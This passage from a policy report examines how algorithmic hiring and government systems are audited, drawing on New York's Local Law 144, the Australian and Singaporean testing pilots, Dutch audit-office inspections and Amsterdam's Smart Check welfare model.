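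For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the published audit would correctly report 0.92.

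### Who decides whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules interpret this to mean the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

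Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives the tool's score 34% of the weight and splits the rest evenly between an interview and a writing test needs an audit, but one that weights all three equally doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

Civil society groups had warned about this in their comments on the draft rules and asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test. Industry groups wanted the test to stay, and the city kept it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

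The law also doesn't cover the vendors that build most of these tools, largely because the city has no authority over companies based elsewhere. An employer has to publish an audit of software it didn't write, and the vendor may hold the data needed for that audit.

### Who counts as independent

An auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the tool's success. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

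Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 and found little agreement on what independence required. Employers' own staff did some early audits, on the theory that a separate department was independent enough. Many interviewees had audited companies they already worked with. Some also sold advice on how to fix the problems they found, while others thought an auditor should never do this. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

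One auditor defended closer ties with clients, saying that working with them on their data made a better audit possible. That help is useful, but a client can get it from another firm.

Access to data caused even more trouble. Vendors worried about trade secrets and sensitive information, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers kept some auditors from getting the data they needed. The guidance on which data to use was so loose that, according to one auditor, a dishonest firm could easily pick records that would give "stellar results", though nobody admitted to doing so.

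Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. The rules prohibit guessing these details, but auditors told the researchers that people in the industry still guessed them from applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. If it had assumed the same about the applicants who advanced, the impact ratio would have been 1 no matter what the tool did.

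Even so, the interviewees mostly supported the law's aims. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the others. Another had seen clients write down for the first time how their AI systems worked and start to discuss who should have a say in how they were used. The 16 interviews can't show how common any of these practices were, because not every firm that had published audits agreed to take part.

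### How many employers posted an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. Wright and colleagues then checked the findings and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed something.

Researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and 14 of those had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it underrepresents restaurants, warehouses and other employers of lower-paid workers.

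These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no automated tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, be hiding a bad result, or have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere.

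The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in the interviews, several auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that four-fifths threshold. Some auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it without explanation before the students began their search.

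Employers had a good reason to withhold bad results. A single continuing violation could cost them at most $547,500 a year, and the city was unlikely to notice it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case that cost far more.

Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half get a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them, but only five of the others do, a reader will find 55 reports and conclude that about 9% of the tools have a problem, when the true figure is 50%.

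### What the published audits contain

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and several universities later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers the resulting 116 audits, published in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had audits that the researchers could find. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Employers also overwrote old reports with new ones at the same web address.

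In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%, so this result is less at odds with the earlier nine out of 386 than it seems. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

The bigger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose another 100 people applied for the job in the example above without giving their sex. If they were all women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 68 out of 300, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.57. If all of them advanced instead, the ratio would rise to 1.40. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit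 that disclosed the number of applicants with missing information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Both numbers show that a reported 0.85 may be much less certain than it looks, though neither shows how many tools are biased.

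Other audits had little connection to the employer that posted them. The rules let employers pool their data with data from other companies using the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from HireVue that seem to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling gives an auditor more data, but employers use different cut-off scores and attract different applicants, so a pooled result may not describe what happens at any of them.

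When an employer has too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead, as auditors did in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores have no connection to race or sex, so such an audit will nearly always find the tool fair. In another report's test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Auditors even disagreed about how to calculate the impact ratio. The ratio compares each group with the most-selected one, so it can't be higher than 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

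Despite these weaknesses, some companies made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" on its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. A public body that receives such a report from a supplier should first check where the data came from and how many applicants it leaves out.

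### The Comptroller checks the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

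In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits the state's public bodies, looked into why. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about such tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

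Better call routing would solve only part of the problem. An applicant who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software produced it or how much weight the employer gave the software's score. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

The Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies with published audits that the department had already checked. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out many of these audits, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

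The gap between one and 17 is the best evidence from New York about the value of a second look. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither. However, nobody has confirmed the 17 possible violations, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had also published something, so the comparison can't show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't.

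The department answered that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, check whether companies renew their audits each year and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also would not commit to fully investigating the Comptroller's 17 cases, although it might look at some.

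Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to start investigations on its own, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. A city that copies the law should state in the text whether its enforcement agency can start investigations on its own.

### What changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local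 Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

With more staff, the department could enforce Local Law 144 more strictly. A public case against an employer that skipped its audit would be much better evidence of stricter enforcement. It would also give other employers a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to them.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's but, from October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This encourages employers to test, whereas employers in New York mostly have a reason to hide the result. But a Connecticut employer can keep an unfavorable result private. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has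 a discriminatory effect. This avoids the problem with New York's law, which requires employers to measure bias but sets no limit on it.

No one knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. To find out, researchers would need results from employers that publish nothing, and from the same tools over several years. They would also need figures for the human recruiters who would otherwise screen applicants, but the law doesn't require anyone to collect them.

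The benefits agency can easily avoid the main design faults of New York's law. It can define the systems it will check by what they do, such as scoring applicants, so that no office can exempt itself by changing how much weight it gives a score. The agency already plans to set a pass mark and to receive a full report directly, neither of which the law requires.

### Australia's pilot in 21 agencies

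In 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency piloted a framework for assessing government uses of AI. Staff in the 21 participating agencies answered questions about their own projects. Unlike in New York, no outside auditors took part, so in this report's terms the exercise was closer to an attestation than to an independent audit.

The framework has two stages. Staff first describe the project and rate its risks by how likely and how serious each harm would be. If every risk is low, a senior official can decide that no further assessment is needed. Otherwise, the team goes on to the second stage and answers detailed questions on subjects such as fairness, reliability, privacy and whether people can contest a decision.

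Most agencies tried the framework only on low-risk uses. That was a sensible way to begin, since few officials would volunteer their most controversial project for a trial. As a result, the pilot provides very little evidence about the fuller second-stage assessment, which is the part that would matter for a system like the benefits agency's screening tool.

Staff also found the risk ratings difficult. This is a more serious weakness than a confusing question later in the form, because the ratings determine whether anybody reads the later questions. An agency could have two people rate each project separately and use the higher rating, although colleagues may miss some of the same risks.

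Worked examples would probably also help, because "moderate harm" is vague. Staff could compare their project with one in which a letter gave 50 people the wrong deadline, or one in which a system delayed one family's rent payment by a month.

Much of the evidence from the pilot comes from a survey of participants. A survey is a good way to learn whether instructions are clear and how long a form takes, but it can't show whether the framework finds faults. Staff may even prefer a form they can finish in an afternoon to one that uncovers a problem and delays their project by six months. The government could have tested whether the framework finds faults by running a trial on past projects with known faults, with and without the framework.

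### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran its pilot in 2025 with the government's media and technology regulator. The pilot's 16 testing firms examined finished applications, such as chatbots and tools that summarize documents, instead of the underlying language models. The application is the right level to test for most buyers.

The testers reported that deciding what to test took much of the effort. General lists of AI risks were of limited use because a hospital summarizing medical records and a bank answering customers' questions worry about different mistakes. The organizations also rarely had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic, unusual and hostile cases, sometimes with help from AI.

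Another lesson was to check the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Suppose the agency's letter-drafting assistant gives an applicant the wrong rent limit. A tester who sees only the letter can't tell whether the assistant retrieved an outdated page or misread the correct one. An outdated page requires a change to the document collection, while a misreading requires a change to the model or its instructions. A tester who could also see the retrieved passages could identify the fault without access to the model's internals.

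The testers also used language models to grade large numbers of answers, but found that people had to calibrate these graders first. For some checks, a simpler program was good enough and cheaper. For example, if the correct rent limit is €840, a program can search the letter for that number.

These lessons are believable because they came from work on real applications, and many of them match what researchers have found elsewhere. But the foundation published methods and general lessons without a common set of results, so readers can't compare how many cases each firm ran, how many faults it found, how many of those the organization confirmed or how many it repaired. The organizations also volunteered, which suggests that they were more willing than most to have their systems tested. Their experience is a poor guide to what happens when a supplier doesn't want an audit.

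Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox later in 2025 and has since begun to accredit testers. The sandbox had supported 30 applications by May 2026, which shows that organizations will accept outside testing when a public body arranges it. The total doesn't measure the quality of the tests, because an application would count toward it even if the tester missed every serious fault.

The sandbox could estimate how many faults the firms miss fairly cheaply by sometimes assigning two firms to the same application and keeping them from comparing notes. Suppose the first firm finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second firm found half of the first firm's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults. Since it found 10, the total is around 20. Together the firms found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many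 fish are in a lake. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Because obvious faults tend to appear on both lists, the real number of missed faults is probably higher than four.

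## What public auditors and journalists found when they inspected systems

National audit offices and journalists choose which systems to inspect and can publish their findings without a supplier's permission, so they avoid several of the conflicts of interest that a hired assessor faces. But they still need evidence, and in the best-documented inspections, most of them Dutch, they often found that the government had very little of it.

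### How an audit office examines an algorithm

In 2020, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, asked ministries to list the most important algorithms they used to predict something or recommend an action. The ministries reported 86, and almost none of them had a complete list of its own. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) also introduced a framework for inspecting them, with about 60 questions in four groups. Each question addresses a particular risk:

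| Group | Example of a question | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the agency documented its arrangements with outside suppliers? | The people who understand the algorithm leave, and nobody can manage it |
| Model and data | Does anyone monitor the model's output? | The model doesn't always work in practice |
| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the effects on data protection? | The agency breaks privacy law |
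| IT controls | Does the agency update access rights when an employee leaves? | Someone without permission changes the algorithm |

All four groups cover ethical principles such as fairness and human autonomy. The auditors use documents and interviews to answer the questions, then score how much risk remains after the agency's precautions. Most questions are about how well an agency manages its algorithm, so the framework resembles a management standard more than a test of error rates.

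The court first tried the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommends which applications to check, a system that detects unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controls access to a building. A private supplier managed one of the three, and a shared government service managed another. In both cases, officials assumed that the organization managing the algorithm had proper IT controls but could not prove it at short notice. The court wrote that where a ministry had outsourced an algorithm, the responsible minister had no information on its quality and referred to the supplier instead. Ministries that relied on the shared government service rather than a private supplier were in much the same position.

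The auditors could examine all of the algorithms, so they did not consider them black boxes. But one ministry had not stored the data its algorithm used, to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check afterwards whether it had treated people fairly. Before a system goes live, an agency should work out with its privacy officer how to resolve this conflict between privacy and auditing, for instance by keeping a small random sample of cases for auditors.

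In another case, the agency had deliberately made its system less transparent. The system flagged applications that had a problem without showing what the problem was, so that staff would investigate for themselves. The experiments with apartment prices suggest that this approach can make sense, because people who saw a model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

### The audit of nine algorithms

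For its next audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) picked nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. Three of the nine passed. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important point.

| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Passed | |
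| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed | |
| Helps decide on housing benefit | Failed | IT controls |
| Helps decide on state pensions | Failed | IT controls |
| Helps decide on pandemic aid for businesses | Failed | IT controls |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | No clear agreements with the supplier, no privacy assessment |
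| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Failed | No documented arrangements for outsourced work |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |

All three systems that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. Many of the faults were basic. For example, six of the nine organizations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

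The passport photo algorithm is the most relevant to a buyer. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced both its development and its management. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report in Dutch, explains that the contract had no clear agreements about the algorithm, which had become a "black box" to the office. The office could not check whether the algorithm still did its job. The audit court warned that this could lead to discrimination, for instance if the software wrongly rejected some groups' photos more often, but it did not find that this had happened.

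In its response in Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), the office said it had already fixed the problem because the supplier could no longer change the algorithm without its knowledge. It also said it had received no complaints from the public. Neither point shows that the algorithm works. The office could know about every update without knowing how each one affected the error rate, and someone whose photo is rejected will probably just take another one rather than complain. A better answer would have been to test the algorithm on a few thousand photos of known quality and break down the results by group, which the office could have done without seeing the supplier's code.

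The agency that collects traffic fines, whose algorithm passed, also relied on another organization, the vehicle registry, for its data. But it had a written agreement on the quality of the registry's service, and it regularly checked availability, performance and disruptions.

The auditors checked precautions and did not measure error rates, so an algorithm that passed could still make many mistakes. They found that some agencies had not measured error rates either. The agency that paid pandemic aid had never analyzed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether it was rejecting the right applications. Other organizations assumed that their systems had processed everyone correctly if no error message appeared.

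The state secretary for digitization promised to work with the agencies on the problems. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise.

Later inspections have found faults in other Dutch systems. In 2021, the court had cited an algorithm that sorts visa applications by risk as an example of a system that only advises officials, but warned that such systems can discriminate and can influence the official's decision. Two years later, journalists reported that the foreign ministry was still using a visa algorithm that its own privacy chief had recommended dropping, according to DutchNews.nl's *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023). Another inspection found that an algorithm the probation service uses in some 44,000 cases a year was wrong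 20% of the time (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

### A survey of 433 systems

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) surveyed 70 government organizations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were still experiments, according to the court's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The organizations had not assessed the risks of 54% of the systems. Among the high-risk systems, a third had no risk assessment, according to a passage quoted in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. Where organizations had assessed the risks, their methods ranged from privacy checks to analyses they had devised themselves, because the government had no common tool for assessing them.

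The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that organizations have an incentive to rate their own systems as low risk, because high-risk systems have to meet extra requirements under the European Union's AI Act. Organizations rated most systems "minimal risk". None said it was using a type of AI that the Act prohibits, but a few were not sure.

For 35% of the systems in use, or about 42, nobody knew whether they were performing as expected, sometimes because the organization had never set a goal. Organizations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had discontinued had performed as well as expected or better, and that they had stopped using them for reasons such as a lack of capacity. These are the organizations' own judgments, and given the other answers, some of them probably rest on very little measurement.

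Only 5% of the systems, about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. Many of the others were experiments or no longer in use, so the share of active systems that were registered may have been higher. But even if all 22 were active, that share would be less than one in five.

The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that thorough risk assessments were important, that the AI Act would make them mandatory for high-risk systems, and that several tools already existed. Outsiders can still struggle to get finished assessments. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, eight missed the legal deadline for a decision.

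### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw an unusual amount of access to its welfare screening system. The system is also a hard test for the idea that transparency leads to good results, since the city did most of what experts recommend.

The city started designing Smart Check in 2019. Its investigations into welfare applications could involve bank statements, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit, and more than half found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. In one document, it projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

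The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

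#### Who approved and who objected

Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This 15-member advisory committee included people on welfare and their advocates. Its feedback led the city to use fewer factors and to drop age. In March 2022, the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the project affected people's fundamental rights. It also considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

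Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a group would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city went ahead anyway. According to the story republished by the Pulitzer Center, elected city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

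#### What the tests found

In the first test, the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of those with it, according to Lighthouse Reports. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

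After the city reweighted the training data to close this gap, internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The reporters later found that full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, were even worse off after the correction.

In the live pilot, the bias reversed, and the model flagged more people but was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. Published accounts disagree on whether people also screened the applications. According to MIT Technology Review, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better relies on caseworkers'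 results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. An agency planning a live trial should have caseworkers screen at least a random sample of the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". That left the screening to caseworkers with biases of their own. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

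#### What the readable design helped with

Because the model was readable, outsiders could see which factors it used and how much weight it gave each one. The short list of factors also gave the Participation Council specific items to object to, although the city could have published such a list for a black-box model too.

The model's design could not show whom its mistakes would harm. Gender was not one of the 15 factors, so reading the model did not reveal how it treated women. The city discovered that the model wrongly flagged women more often only by linking the scores to information the model never used and counting the errors. A readable model can show that an extra address raises the score, but not whether people with several addresses make more mistakes in their applications. Being able to read the model also gave no one a clear explanation of why the bias reversed.

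The reporters needed outcomes for real applicants, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they instead sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This method requires trusting the city, which could have made the numbers up, but the reporters saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

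They did find that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. For example, it couldn't recreate the original split between training and test cases. The differences didn't change the conclusions, but an agency buying a system should treat this kind of gap as a serious warning, because an assessor who doesn't know which cases a model was trained on can't be sure that a test is fair. The agency should require its supplier to archive the exact data split and the code behind every reported result.

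Few investigations get this much cooperation. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. In Rotterdam, officials accidentally sent reporters key information, according to Feathers. In Denmark, researchers asked NNIT, which develops fraud-control algorithms for the welfare system, about its contracts. The company cited confidentiality and did not disclose whether it had looked into possible effects on human rights, according to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

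### What governments publish about their own AI

Most people will never see an inspection report about a system that affects them. They have to rely on what the government publishes, which is often incomplete.

The New York State Comptroller, whose staff also checked the enforcement of Local Law 144, has audited how governments in the state manage their own AI. In 2023, the Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" in New York City, based on a sample of agencies that included the police and child services. In a 2025 audit, the Comptroller concluded that the state government had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies either.

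The Comptroller's follow-up found that, as of April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent standards for all agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city said its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but nobody can tell how many tools are missing without a complete inventory. A new city law requires an office to analyze agencies' algorithms and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the city has budgeted six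 positions for it.

Since February 2025, Australia has required many federal agencies to publish an AI transparency statement. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) describes an attempt to find all the statements six months later. There was no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to write one. The researchers searched the web as a member of the public might, then went through agencies' websites one by one.

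The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the policy, later gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies, and the researchers understood that the agency considered all of them compliant. One was a preventive health agency that, according to the government's directory, had stopped operating in 2014. The researchers found no website or statement for it. They also identified 30 other bodies that the policy might cover but could not find statements for them. Some of these bodies may be exempt, and a failed search doesn't prove that no statement exists. For example, the researchers found the weather bureau's statement only after the bureau had moved to a new website.

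The researchers collected 110 statements and read them all:

| What the statement lacked | Statements out of 110 |
|---|---|
| A clear answer on whether the agency uses AI | 5 |
| Confirmation that the agency had appointed a responsible official | 11 |
| Any mention of human oversight | 14 |
| Specific information on how AI affects the public, beyond the wording of the official standard | 19 |

The Treasury wrote that it has no uses of AI that people "may directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". A reader can't tell whether the Treasury's AI has no contact with the public, has only minor effects, or has major effects that an official reviews. The Treasury took the wording almost directly from the government's standard, which combines three questions in one sentence. The agency that oversees the policy could fix this by asking them separately.

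Other agencies did much better. IP Australia, which handles patents and trademarks, said that the public directly uses its fully automated trademark checker. The researchers found such specific examples the most useful part of the statements. Since December 2025, agencies have had to start keeping internal registers of their AI uses and assessing the impact of some of them, but they don't have to describe the registers or the assessments in their statements.

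One member of the study's team classified all the statements, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The researchers also didn't check whether the statements were true, so an agency could get full marks for one that was detailed but completely inaccurate.

Public bodies in the United Kingdom use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe what an algorithmic tool does, who is responsible for it and how staff use the results. The form became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but the Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. These records are also attestations, since the department that uses the tool writes them.

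### What inspections added to the paperwork

The documents in these cases left out what an inspector needed to know more often than they contained proven falsehoods, which were rare. The passport office's contract had no terms on how anyone would check the algorithm. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register correctly described a model with 15 data points and a pilot that would decide its future, but the city wrote it before the pilot had produced any results. An agency that reads a supplier's documents should therefore shift some of its time from looking for false statements to listing what is missing.

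Different inspections also found different kinds of faults. The Dutch auditors worked mainly from documents and interviews, and learned what agencies didn't know about their own systems. The Smart Check reporters had results for real applicants, so they could measure who was wrongly flagged. Neither method replaces the other. The auditors' framework might have caught Amsterdam's poor record of how it split its data, but an agency could pass every question about access rights and passwords and still use a model that flags the wrong people.

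The auditors deliberately chose algorithms they expected to have problems, so the court's result does not show that two thirds of government algorithms are badly managed. The court itself warns against drawing general conclusions. Even in a random sample of nine, six failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Journalists also tend to investigate systems that already look suspicious. Amsterdam's openness probably biases the evidence in the opposite direction, since a city that is confident in its system has less reason to hide it.

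An audit office could get a better estimate by drawing systems at random and testing each one on real cases. It would need a complete list of systems to do this, and neither the Dutch government nor New York City had one when auditors last checked.
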